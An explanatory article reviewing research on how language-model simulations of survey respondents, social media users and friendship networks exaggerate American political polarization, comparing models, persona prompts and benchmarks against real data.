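Opus 4.6's simulated Trump voters were less extreme than real ones, since fewer of them had strong opinions. They were also more favourable to Trump on average, because the model left out almost everyone who disapproved of him. GPT-5.1's simulated voters were both more extreme and more favourable. This difference doesn't show up in total approval, which both models overstated by nearly the same amount.

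### Two models and two kinds of Republican

Pew Research Center compared the models on the January survey, where the average error was 11.4 points for Opus 4.6 and 13.3 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of scales, with answers like "extremely" or "not at all", while Opus 4.6 tended to choose the middle. Both wrongly estimated that nearly all Americans were concerned about the price of gasoline, but GPT-5.1 rated most as very concerned and Opus 4.6 rated most as somewhat concerned.

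The choice of model also changed what Republicans seemed to believe:

| Share of Republicans who | Real people | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say Republicans in Congress are obliged to support Trump's policies | 38% | 19% | 73% |
| Call China an enemy of the US | 28% | 15% | 44% |
| Oppose sending ground troops to Venezuela | 64% | 100% | 78% |
| View Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, favourably | 74% | 85% | 37% at most |

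On the first question, GPT-5.1 depicted a party that wanted Congress to follow the president, and Opus 4.6 depicted one even more independent-minded than the real party. The researchers conclude that GPT-5.1 generally portrayed Republicans as fervent Trump supporters, while Opus 4.6 gave far more of them mixed or moderate views. This summary fits the first two rows well but the other two less well. Most of GPT-5.1's Republicans disliked a member of Trump's cabinet, and 72% of Opus 4.6's *strongly* opposed sending troops to Venezuela, compared with 43% of real Republicans.

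GPT-5.1 also sometimes removed partisan differences. All of its twins were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country and said that their side had been losing more often than winning in politics, even though a Republican was president. The real figures were 69% and 63%, and Opus 4.6 was within a point of both. But on whether there are clear solutions to most of the country's big problems, GPT-5.1 was almost exactly right at 57%, while Opus 4.6 was 31 points too low.

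The researchers found no topic or type of question on which one model was reliably better. A pollster therefore couldn't know when to use Opus 4.6 and when to use GPT-5.1 without first surveying real people, which would make the models' answers unnecessary.

### The limits of the test

The researchers say that newer models, or better ways of building twins, could produce smaller errors. Their budget and schedule limited which surveys they could use, and most of the questions were about politics. They also say that asking a model directly for a group's percentages is generally more accurate than asking twins one at a time, but they used twins to see where and how the answers went wrong. The average error of 12 points therefore applies to this design, and other kinds of AI polling could do better or worse.

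Twins built from long interviews instead of survey answers may do better. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* cites a project whose interview-based twins reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, another long-running survey of Americans. The paper defines relative accuracy as the twins' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers and their twins match 68%, the relative accuracy is 85%. Relative accuracy measures individual answers, so it can't be compared directly with the errors in percentages above.

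Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the answer, also tried to build the best synthetic poll it could. It concludes in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that such polls can reproduce the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but fail on almost everything else and when the results are broken down by group. Presidential approval is among the most prominent political questions, yet Opus 4.6 overstated it by 9 points in January and 12 in April.

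## Simulated partisans on social media

Pew Research Center's digital twins could only choose from a fixed set of answers. A simulated partisan on social media writes its own posts and decides whom to follow, so it can be too partisan in more ways. Its exaggerations can also influence other simulated users. Researchers have compared simulated replies with those of real people on X (formerly Twitter), and simulated networks with real ones.

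### Writing replies as real users

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) used a public collection of 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 US presidential election. From it they selected 1,186 people with at least 50 earlier tweets and had language models reply to the same tweets these people had replied to, so each simulated reply has a real counterpart.

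The researchers used a larger and a smaller model from each of three developers: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 from Google, two models from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek V3 and a small version of V2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They gave each model two prompts. The short prompt gave only a number for the user's political leaning, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The long prompt left out the number but included the username, the bio and 30 of the user's tweets, so the model had to infer the user's politics.

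An automatic classifier labelled each tweet as pro-Democratic (−1), neutral (0) or pro-Republican (+1). A user's leaning was the average label of 50 of her tweets. An average above 0.25 made her a Republican (+1), one below −0.25 made her a Democrat (−1), and anything between was neutral (0). The researchers then calculated how closely replies followed this category. They call the result ideological consistency, but it has nothing to do with how a person's views on different issues relate to one another, so "alignment" is a clearer name:

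alignment = 1 − average of |user's category − reply's label| / 2

If half of a Republican's replies are pro-Republican (scored 1) and half are neutral (scored 0.5), her alignment is 0.75. A simulation that makes all her replies pro-Republican scores 1, so it looks more faithful to her politics even though it is less like her. A good simulation should therefore match the human score.

### Thirty tweets instead of a number

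About 45% of DeepSeek V3's replies for Republican users matched their leaning with the short prompt, compared with 95% with the long prompt. For neutral users, the model's share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The larger Gemini model came closest to the real users' political output with the long prompt, while the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models portrayed users as much more reliably partisan than they were.

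The paper's supplementary counts show how the classifier labelled all the replies. These are the shares with the long prompt:

| | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Mistral, larger model | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| Mistral, smaller model | 65% | 7% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 8% | 29% |
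| DeepSeek V2, small version | 60% | 13% | 27% |

Real users often replied without openly supporting either side, and the simulations lost some or most of these neutral replies, depending on the model. The added partisan replies were all pro-Democratic, and the share of pro-Republican replies fell. The counts can't show whether the models leaned left or whether many users with a Democratic record happened to write neutral replies on these occasions.

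The long prompt also made replies more toxic. Nudo and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, which scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion, and counted a reply as toxic if it scored above 0.6 out of 1. About 5% of real replies were toxic. The models wrote few toxic replies with the short prompt but more with the long one. With the long prompt, Google's two models exceeded the human rate.

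The researchers also ranked each simulated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. If a model reproduced a user's usual range, about half of its replies would be more toxic than that user's median tweet. For most models, more than half were, and many of Gemma 3's replies were at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet in the prompt.

Simulated users also overused their side's symbols. DeepSeek V3 used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real people did, and some hashtags, such as #MAGA, appeared 10 to 15 times as often in simulated replies as in real ones. A few other partisan hashtags were slightly less common in simulated replies than in real ones.

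In one published example, a tweet criticised non-voters and people planning protest votes against Joe Biden. A real user replied that the tweet's author should think before voting for Biden and losing rights. Gemma 3, simulating that user, began by agreeing with the tweet, then accused the "radical left" of destroying everything and called Biden a menace. Its reply was more heated than the real one and made less sense as a response to the tweet.

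In small samples, the simulated replies had a more varied vocabulary than real ones, but as the researchers pooled more replies, the simulated vocabulary became more repetitive than the real one. We would expect this if each reply sounds lively but different simulated users share a stock of phrases. On this measure, the long prompt brought the models closer to real users.

### Why more history brought more exaggeration

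Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to how language models learn to predict the next word. Slogans and party labels strongly predict the words around them, so a model given 30 tweets by one person may repeat the most distinctive political signals and lose the less frequent features that distinguished that person from others. This resembles the representativeness heuristic, except that the comparison is between words instead of survey answers.

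The experiment didn't test this explanation, and its design suggests simpler ones. The 30 tweets came from a collection about the election, so they showed the model only the political side of each person. The researchers acknowledge that a general tweet history might have given different results. The long prompt also told the model to let the user's bio guide its tone and priorities, which could easily lead it to express the user's identity in every reply.

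The two prompts differ in more than length, since one gives a political leaning as a number and the other gives 30 political tweets without stating a leaning. A number such as −0.64 may also be a poor way to tell a model about someone's politics. In one case, the small DeepSeek model discussed the prompt instead of replying to the tweet. The study therefore shows that 30 political tweets produced more exaggeration than a number did, but not that exaggeration increases with each additional tweet. Giving the same model 5, 10, 20 and 30 tweets would test that.

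### Did the models caricature the right more than the left?

Nudo and colleagues say that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but they don't give an overall figure for the difference. When they compared individual hashtags, they found only a slight excess on the Republican side. The supplementary counts point the other way. The table shows how many hashtags and emojis there were per 100 replies, using the long prompt for the models:

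| | Hashtags, pro-Democratic | Hashtags, pro-Republican | Emojis, pro-Democratic | Emojis, pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 3.5 | 4.0 | 30 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.8 | 9.6 | 92 | 60 |
| Mistral, larger model | 48 | 42 | 85 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 65 | 54 | 107 | 91 |

DeepSeek V3 used about 19 times as many hashtags as real people in pro-Democratic replies and about 14 times as many in pro-Republican ones. The three smaller models also exaggerated hashtags and emojis more in pro-Democratic replies.

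These counts are inconclusive because they sort replies by content rather than by the user's party, and the human figures rest on only 27 pro-Democratic and 49 pro-Republican hashtags. The data also seem to contain a mistake, because the paper's percentages imply that 66 pro-Republican replies contained a hashtag, which is impossible with only 49 hashtags. Still, the study offers only weak evidence that models caricature the right more harshly, at least in style. Shor and colleagues found larger errors for Republicans in survey answers, which is better evidence of an imbalance but doesn't show how models write.

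### Which sentences make a persona too partisan?

A persona prompt built from survey answers can express partisanship in several ways. Michailidis and colleagues removed these cues step by step, a method called ablation, to find out what each contributed. They wrote a persona for each respondent they sampled from the 2020 American National Election Studies.

The researchers first removed the lists of people and groups that the respondent loves or hates, then also the sentence about party, such as "You are a strong Democrat", and finally the sentence about the 2020 vote. Even the most reduced personas kept the respondent's general ideology, such as slightly liberal, as well as the problems they considered most important, their demographics and their interests.

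Before any interaction, each persona answered a questionnaire with feeling thermometers for both parties and questions about character traits and whom it would follow online. The main results are for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, but the researchers report consistent results for three other models, including the much newer GPT-5.4 mini.

The average thermometer gap was 15 points wider for the full personas than for the people they were based on. Removing the love and hate lists reduced the gap to the human value, and further removals took it below that. The method partly produces this result, because the lists come from thermometer ratings, including ratings of the parties. A prompt containing "You love Democrats" therefore almost gives the model the answer, in exaggerated form. The match with the human value is also only between averages.

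The trait questions asked whether each party's members were intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean. For the good traits, the researchers calculated:

trait gap = share attributed to own party − share attributed to the other party

A persona that calls its own party intelligent and honest but not generous, and gives the other party none of these traits, has a good-trait gap of two-thirds. The bad-trait gap is calculated the same way and is negative for a polarized persona. With the full prompt, both gaps were close to their maximum size. Every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats, even though "don't know" was an option.

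Removing the love and hate lists, which had fixed the thermometer gap, had almost no effect on these judgments. The judgments and the reluctance to follow members of the other party softened only when the party sentence was removed too. A researcher who checked only the thermometer would have thought that removing the lists had made the personas realistic. The election survey has no comparable trait questions, so nobody can say how far the personas were from their human counterparts, but such complete agreement would be very surprising in any real party.

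### Five hundred simulated users

Michailidis and colleagues then put 500 personas on a simulated platform similar to Twitter and ran it for 5,000 steps, repeating each version ten times. At each step, one simulated user reads ten posts, then reposts one, shares a news headline with a comment, or does nothing. A user who reposts a post sees its author's short biography and follower count, and decides whether to follow the author.

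In the main version, five of the ten posts come from accounts the user follows, and an algorithm picks the other five, favouring posts from the opposing party. Users therefore see plenty of opponents. But they get a chance to follow one only after reposting her, whereas a real person might follow an opposing politician to keep an eye on him or argue with him. The simulation leaves out that kind of cross-party tie, which could make its networks look more divided. (Results were similar when the feed simply showed the ten newest posts.)

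To measure segregation, the researchers used the E-I index, which compares external ties between the parties with internal ties within them:

E-I index = (external ties − internal ties) / (external ties + internal ties)

The index is −1 when nobody follows an opponent and 0 when half of all ties cross party lines. If 20 of 100 ties cross, the index is (20 − 80) / 100, or −0.6.

With full personas, virtually no ties crossed party lines. Removing only the love and hate lists from the personas did not change this, but removing the party sentence as well increased cross-party ties by a large and statistically significant amount. Posts by strong partisans also lost some of their advantage in attracting reposts.

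The same removals had little effect when the researchers made them only in the public biographies, which are all that other users see of an author besides her posts. So the segregation came mainly from what each simulated user's own prompt said about her, rather than from how others saw her profile.

An earlier simulation, by Larooij and Törnberg in 2025, used the same kind of platform and the same love and hate lists to test ways of improving social media. News coverage of it suggested that social media probably can't be fixed. But if the personas refuse almost all contact with the other party, a new feed algorithm is unlikely to bring the parties together, even if it might do so with real people. Michailidis and colleagues, who include Törnberg, recommend that anyone making a claim about a platform's design vary the design while keeping the personas fixed. The earlier conclusions now need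 testing with other personas, though Michailidis and colleagues don't show that they were wrong.

### Real networks as a yardstick

Political networks are hard to benchmark because most profiles don't reveal a user's politics. Michailidis and colleagues used two studies of Twitter as benchmarks. In one, covering about 4,000 US legislators, 21.5% of connections crossed party lines. In the other, which covered the 2012 elections, Halberstam and Knight inferred users' politics from the politicians they followed. They found that 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals.

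No version of the personas matched everything:

| Removed from the persona | Thermometer gap | Judgments of character | Ties across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points too wide | Near the maximum gap | Virtually none |
| Love and hate lists | Matches the survey | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |
| Lists and party | Too narrow | Less divided | Republicans near 21.5%, Democrats still below |
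| Lists, party and vote | Narrower still | Less divided still | Democrats near 21.5% too |

The personas that felt about as warmly towards the parties as real people did still formed almost completely segregated networks. When simulated Democrats did follow enough Republicans, the gap between the personas' thermometer ratings of the two parties was too narrow. Someone could defend any of the three reduced versions as the "correct" persona by citing one of the benchmarks.

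The paper describes the reduced personas' networks as moving towards "almost full integration". That is hard to reconcile with the benchmark, since a network in which 21.5% of ties cross party lines has an E-I index of −0.57, and full integration would mean an index near 0.

The benchmarks don't represent ordinary users. Legislators have professional reasons to follow or avoid colleagues from the other party. Halberstam and Knight's users had chosen to follow politicians, so they were probably stronger partisans than most. Both datasets also come from unusual periods, an election and the 2020 pandemic. If ordinary people form more cross-party ties than these groups, the full personas are even less accurate than they seem.

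The simulation may have reproduced one partisan difference for the wrong reason. In the questionnaire, 46% of the most reduced Democratic personas and 22% of the Republican ones said they would follow a member of the other party. Republicans were also more reluctant in Halberstam and Knight's data. But a later field experiment on Twitter found that people in both parties preferred their own side about equally when deciding whom to connect with, so the difference in the earlier data may reflect who was available to follow.

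### The salience hypothesis

Michailidis and colleagues offer the salience hypothesis as a possible explanation for the exaggeration. Survey respondents give an opinion on every topic, whether or not they care about it. A respondent may rate the National Rifle Association (NRA) at 5 degrees and not think about it again for a year. The persona prompt restates her rating as "You hate the NRA". The model receives this statement before every decision, and it appears as important as her religion or her job.

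Under the hypothesis, telling the model to ignore politics may not help, because even a sentence such as "You never talk about politics" mentions the topic and could make the model more likely to bring it up.

In an earlier workshop version of the research, *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) stated without qualification that cross-party ties were missing because the models treated persona statements as instructions. The October 2026 paper calls salience only one possible explanation, which is all the evidence supports. Removing political sentences from a prompt would make almost any model behave less politically, whether the problem was salience, stereotypes about strong Democrats, or crudely rounding a 90-degree rating up to "love".

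The researchers tried to test salience, that is, whether political sentences mattered only because they made up much of the prompt. If so, adding an unrelated sentence might dilute their effect. The researchers added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the rest, but political polarization stayed the same in every version.

That isn't very strong evidence, because one sentence about soccer is a small addition to a prompt that already mentions podcasts and wine tasting. A longer description of someone's family, work and hobbies might have more effect.

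They also measured how much soccer divided the network. As they removed political sentences, soccer lovers and haters separated more, although not steadily. This fits the hypothesis, since each remaining sentence should influence the model more. But the effect soon levelled off, and soccer never divided users as much as politics did. If models treated every sentence as an equally important instruction, hating soccer should have mattered about as much as hating Donald Trump. Models have presumably also learned from their training that politics divides people more than soccer does (at least in the United States), and a simulated soccer hater may see few posts about soccer to act on.

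A more direct test would use a survey that asks how much each issue matters to the respondent. Researchers could then build one persona from all of a person's answers, a second from only her answers on issues she cares about, and a third from the same number of answers chosen at random. If the second persona were more realistic than the third, that would support the salience hypothesis specifically. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that interviews might help for the same reason, since people mostly bring up what matters to them.

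They also recommend that researchers publish persona prompts in full, including rules such as the 90-degree threshold, and test different wordings. They cite a 2026 study by Ye and colleagues in which switching personas between prose and a bulleted list changed simulated users' cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points. With effects that large, a persona's format could influence a simulation's results more than the political factor being studied.

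### Asking models who would be friends

A simpler way to simulate a network is to give a model a list of people and ask whom a persona would befriend. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, did this with 50 personas described by gender, age, race, religion and party. Homophily is the tendency to form ties with similar people. They measured it as a ratio:

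cross-party ratio = observed share of cross-party ties / share expected if party didn't matter

A ratio of 1 means party makes no difference, and lower values mean more homophily. With two parties of equal size, about half of all ties should cross party lines by chance, so a ratio of 0.34 means about 17% do. Unlike a raw percentage, the ratio accounts for the parties' sizes.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the main model, had a ratio of 0.18 when it saw only the personas and 0.34 when it also saw the friendships formed so far. In Halberstam and Knight's Twitter data, the ratio was 0.53 even among people who follow politicians. GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3.1 model created no cross-party friendships. But the models seemed to underestimate how much real people sort by race and religion, so they weren't exaggerating every kind of similarity.

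Party could have been standing in for other traits, so Chang and colleagues shuffled the personas' characteristics to make party unrelated to race, religion, age and gender. Politics still divided the network most. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its choices, it mentioned party in 87% of cases and religion in 43%. (Such explanations aren't a reliable guide to how a model decides, but these agree with the other results.)

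Adding hobbies and interests to the personas didn't reduce political homophily either. GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated the interests from each persona's demographics and party, and it listed "social justice" for 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans, so the interests also signaled party. The soccer test avoided this problem by giving personas from both parties the same interest, but polarization still didn't fall.

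### Real people's reports of their friends

*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) is the newest comparison, and its benchmark includes ordinary people. It used personas based on 100 respondents to the American National Election Studies' 2020–2022 Social Media Study. The survey asked respondents how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Each persona included the respondent's demographics, religion and 2020 vote, and five open models chose its friends from the other 99 personas.

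Both Llama 3.1 models and the larger Qwen2.5 model gave Democrats and Republicans too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. The larger Llama model's errors exceeded one point on the five-point scale. Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen2.5 model instead gave nearly everyone too few Republican friends, including Republicans themselves. A larger model wasn't necessarily more accurate, since only the larger of the two Qwen2.5 models strongly separated the parties.

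Part of both errors may come from how the researchers converted friendships into survey answers. They divided the share of a persona's friends who belonged to a party into five equal ranges, so a share above 80% counted as 5, or "all". But a real person whose friends are 85% Democrats would probably not say that all of them are. This pushes high shares up and low shares down, which makes the simulated parties look more separate than they are.

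The sample could explain some of the missing Republicans. It had 43 people who voted Democratic, 34 who voted Republican and 23 who voted for neither or didn't vote. A model that picked friends at random would give a typical persona about 34% Republican voters, which counts as 2 on the scale, and 43% Democratic voters, which counts as 3. Real Republicans often live and work among other Republicans, and the survey also counted family, who aren't chosen from a list. These problems affect all five models equally, though, so they can't explain why the models differ from one another.

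A simulated network could have a realistic structure but an unrealistic partisan mix among people's friends. Tonin and colleagues compared their 1,000 simulated networks with real friendship networks on five structural measures, such as the average number of friends and how often a person's friends know each other. About a third resembled the real networks on all five. Networks in which the model judged one potential friend at a time almost never did, but for several models, reported partisan contact was closer to the survey with that method than with longer lists.

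Even a simulation with the right share of cross-party ties could surround a particular Republican with the wrong mix of people. That would matter if the simulation were then used to study who persuades her. The researchers compared pairs of networks that the same model had generated and that were almost equally sorted by vote. For some groups, the same persona's contact with a party still differed by about a full point on average between the two networks.

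## Attempts to build less exaggerated partisans

Removing partisan statements from a persona prompt makes simulated social media users less hostile to the other party, but it also removes true information about the people they portray. Other researchers have added information instead. Their attempts also test what causes the exaggeration. For example, if a long life story makes a simulated Republican realistic, then a lack of detail in earlier personas was probably part of the cause.

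### Interviews with invented people

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), Kang, Moon and colleagues gave simulated partisans long first-person backstories in the form of interview transcripts. The ten interview questions come from the American Voices Project, an oral history project at Stanford. They begin with the story of the person's life and move on to friends, neighbourhood, political views, race and health. A model answers the questions one at a time, with its earlier answers in its context. The interviews average about 2,100 words.

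The researchers wrote the backstories with base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as helpful assistants. Base models tend to produce stray computer code or remarks by a second speaker, so another model, Gemini 2.0, checked each answer and rejected those that contained such material or contradicted earlier ones. The published examples still contain some oddities. A Democrat born in India later mentions "white men like myself", and a Republican looks forward to getting COVID-19.

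This produced about 41,000 invented people, whom the researchers then had to match to real survey respondents. GPT-4o looked for stated facts about six traits: age, gender, education, income, race and party. When a backstory didn't mention a trait, a model answered a question about it 40 times in the persona's voice, and the answers gave a probability for each option. The match score for a respondent and a backstory multiplies six probabilities:

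match = P(same age group) · P(same gender) · … · P(same party)

If a backstory has a 50% chance of fitting the respondent's age group and a 40% chance of fitting her education, and certainly fits the other four traits, the score is 0.2. An algorithm then gives each respondent a different backstory, chosen to make the total score as high as possible. The simulated sample roughly matches the survey's mix of parties and ages, but the backstories describe invented events, so they are not digital twins.

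### When a simulated Democrat should be wrong

Real Democrats hold mistaken beliefs about Republicans, so a faithful simulation of a Democrat should reproduce those beliefs, but a faithful simulation of a Republican should not match them. Kang and colleagues call a model's adoption of a persona "deep" if the model answers as a member of the group would, and "shallow" if it answers as outsiders imagine a member would.

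Suppose 10% of Republicans would support closing polling stations in Democratic towns, and Democrats think 40% would. The table shows three ways a simulation could get this wrong.

| | Republicans' own support | Democrats' estimate of it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| One accurate picture of Republicans | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| One exaggerated picture of Republicans | 40% | 40% | 0 |
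| Everything shifted upwards | 40% | 70% | 30 |

A model that uses the same picture of Republicans to simulate Republicans and to simulate Democrats' views of them will fail at one of these tasks. Correcting the model's stereotype would make the simulated Republican more accurate, but the simulated Democrat would then understand Republicans better than real Democrats do. In the last row, the difference is right but both answers are wrong, so a researcher has to check the answers as well as the difference.

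Kang and colleagues tried to reproduce three surveys of Americans:

- In 2022, Pew Research Center asked partisans to compare each party's members with other Americans on five traits, such as honesty and intelligence.
- In 2021, Alia Braley and others asked partisans whether they would support six ways of undermining democracy, such as ignoring court rulings, and whether most of their opponents would.
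- In 2018, Samantha Moore-Berg and others asked partisans how warmly they felt towards each party and how warmly they thought the other side felt.

The researchers compared simulated and human answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Suppose a simulation moves the 20% of people who chose either end of a five-option scale one option closer to the middle. If the scale has a length of 1, neighboring options are 0.25 apart, so the distance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

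### The backstories made partisans more hostile

The main measure for the trait ratings is the difference between how a party's supporters and opponents rate it. The figures below are averages across the two parties, and the standard deviations are calculated from the published effect sizes.

| | Difference in ratings | Standard deviation | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.62 | 0.72 | – |
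| Mistral-Small, list of facts including party | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-Small, backstory from one question | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-Small, full interview | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, full interview | 1.29 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, full interview plus expert notes | 1.38 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Every simulation, including those not shown here, made the two sides' ratings too similar. The backstories helped by making simulated partisans *more* hostile. Given only a list of facts, Mistral-Small hardly distinguished between the parties, whereas the chat models that Michailidis and colleagues tested attributed nearly every bad trait to the other side. Most of the improvement came from the simplest backstory, a reply to "Tell me about yourself". The full interview added little on this survey, and with two versions of Qwen it matched real Republicans less well than the short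 backstory did.

GPT-4o came closest to the real difference, but its answers were only half as spread out as people's. It worked from a backstory and notes by a simulated political scientist, much like the "expert reflections" in Pew Research Center's twins, and it rarely chose answers such as "a lot more immoral". On the questions about undermining democracy, it exaggerated the difference between what Republicans or Democrats would support and what their opponents expected, by 3% in one direction and 25% in the other. Its answers were again about half as spread out as people's.

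Backstories most clearly reduced exaggeration in the guesses about warmth. Given a list of facts, Qwen2.5-72B put one of the two gaps between guessed and real feelings at 4.50, almost four times the actual 1.18. The full interview reduced it to 1.06. A few sentences stating the same facts in the first person ("I am a Republican") reduced it to 0.73 and matched real Republicans' answers about as well as the interview did (a distance of 0.080 compared with 0.079), so at least some of the original exaggeration came from the format of the prompt. For Democrats, the interview was clearly better.

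Kang and colleagues also varied the backstories themselves, using Mistral-Small and the warmth survey. Longer backstories and consistent ones both worked better. Rejecting flawed answers reduced the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. The result for length is harder to interpret, because the interviews had one, two, five or ten questions and the question about political views is the sixth. If the researchers kept the questions in order, only the longest interviews included it, which could explain part of the gain.

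### What happens when a model fills in the details

Backstories that a model invents can introduce their own bias. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of persona, each leaving more to the model than the last. The first contains only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. In the second, a model adds facts such as income and occupation. In the third, it also adds subjective traits, including political affiliation. In the fourth, it writes a free description of the person.

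The researchers created 1,000 personas of each kind for every US state and asked how they would vote. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered for them, the simulated 2024 electorate moved further left as the model wrote more of each persona. With the free descriptions, every state voted Democratic. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the model had presumably learned the results of those elections. Prompts that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference.

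The whole electorate shifted, which doesn't show that the parties moved apart. A model could generate too many Democrats and still portray each one accurately. Outside of voting, personas with more invented detail were also more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one.

Matching backstories to survey respondents by party, as Kang and colleagues did, should prevent the simplest version of this error because the surplus Democratic backstories go unused. Matching can't help if the invented Republicans are atypical. In most of Kang and colleagues' comparisons, simulated Republicans were less accurate than simulated Democrats, though the backstories may not be the reason.

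### When the persona decides too much

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built personas entirely from the answers that 14,000 people in 28 countries gave to the European Social Survey. Each persona listed 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their life, and how much they identified with each of 21 values, such as following traditions. Answering as these personas, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then took 15 questions that the real people had also answered, on topics such as trust, immigration and climate change.

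The researchers measured how much of the variation in answers the 31 attributes could predict:

explained variation = R² · (variance of synthetic answers / variance of human answers)

R² is the share of a source's own variance that the attributes predict. Multiplying it by the ratio of the source's variance to the variance of the human answers puts people and models on the same scale, as a percentage of the human variance.

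| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation the persona predicts | 19.2% | 61.7% | 46.8% |
| Variation it doesn't predict | 80.8% | 25.5% | 14.7% |
| Total | 100% | 87.2% | 61.5% |

Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the model's answer far more firmly than the same traits determine a real person's. The persona leaves out most of what makes people differ, and the models add nothing comparable. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly didn't help, because its answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people with similar profiles.

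The models were good at finding the typical answer for a profile. Their answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated average for people with the same attributes, compared with 0.44 for real people's own answers. But their correlations with the answers of the actual person each persona was based on were only 0.28 and 0.26, so a model like this can do well at comparing broad groups while being a poor digital twin of an individual.

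None of these personas named a party. Over-determination therefore doesn't depend on stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, although such stereotypes could make it worse. The models leaned most on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld GPT-5-mini's leading attribute for each question, the second most important one took over on 13 of the 15 questions. Deleting a party label from an American persona might similarly give more weight to her ideology or her last vote. (The values always came last in the prompt, directly before the question, so their position may explain some of their influence.)

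### Adding noise instead of people

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found the same problem in simulations of American partisans and measured ideological consistency directly. One of their three surveys asked 622 Americans 14 questions about climate, banks, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered them again ten days later. The models received each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. In this table, 1 means the simulation matches real people.

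| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Partisan gap | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did worst on every measure, so newer and stronger models don't necessarily portray partisans better. However, it answered all 14 questions at once, while the other two answered them separately, which may have made its answers more consistent.

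A wide partisan gap can by itself raise the correlation between issues. After Bang and colleagues adjusted each party's simulated answers to match its real totals on every question, the correlations were still 1.21 times the human value for Qwen and 2.03 times for Gemma, compared with 1.06 to 1.07 for a second sample of real people. Some of the excess, and for Gemma a lot of it, must therefore come from too much consistency among simulated supporters of the same party.

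Researchers often try to make simulated people more diverse by raising the temperature, adding backstories, or telling the model that real people don't follow a single party line. These methods can lower the correlations simply by making answers more random. A standard formula from the theory of measurement shows why:

observed correlation = true correlation · √(reliability of first question · reliability of second question)

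Reliability here is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. If two issues have a true correlation of 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.3. A simulation whose true correlations are twice as high as they should be can therefore produce the right observed correlations if its answers are random enough.

Under the usual remedies, Qwen's personas were only 33% to 59% as reliable as real people. When Bang and colleagues simulated a second round of questions, 15% to 18% of the answers changed sides, compared with 8% when real people answered twice, ten days apart. A pollster would have reported a change in opinion that never happened. When the researchers made the same personas answer consistently, the match with human correlations got worse again.

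The instruction to avoid the party line also made members of a party more alike. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it narrowed the partisan gap from 2.23 to 1.65 times the human value, but the spread within each party fell from 0.41 to 0.33. Jeoung and colleagues' corrective prompts could have had the same side effect, but their measure wouldn't have shown it.

The backstories in this test were much shorter than Kang and colleagues' interviews, and assistant models wrote them because base versions of these models weren't available. Still, the result raises a question about the interviews. Partisans simulated with Mistral-Small had a standard deviation of 0.93 on the trait ratings, larger than the human 0.72, but Kang and colleagues don't report whether the same persona would give the same ratings twice.

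### Giving partisans stable disagreements

Bang and colleagues' own method adds differences that stay with a simulated person from one question to the next. Each persona keeps its demographic and political profile and receives three random additions:

- a level of interest in politics
- the importance of six broad values, such as tradition and security
- for each issue area, whether the person is more liberal or more conservative than most people who share her general politics

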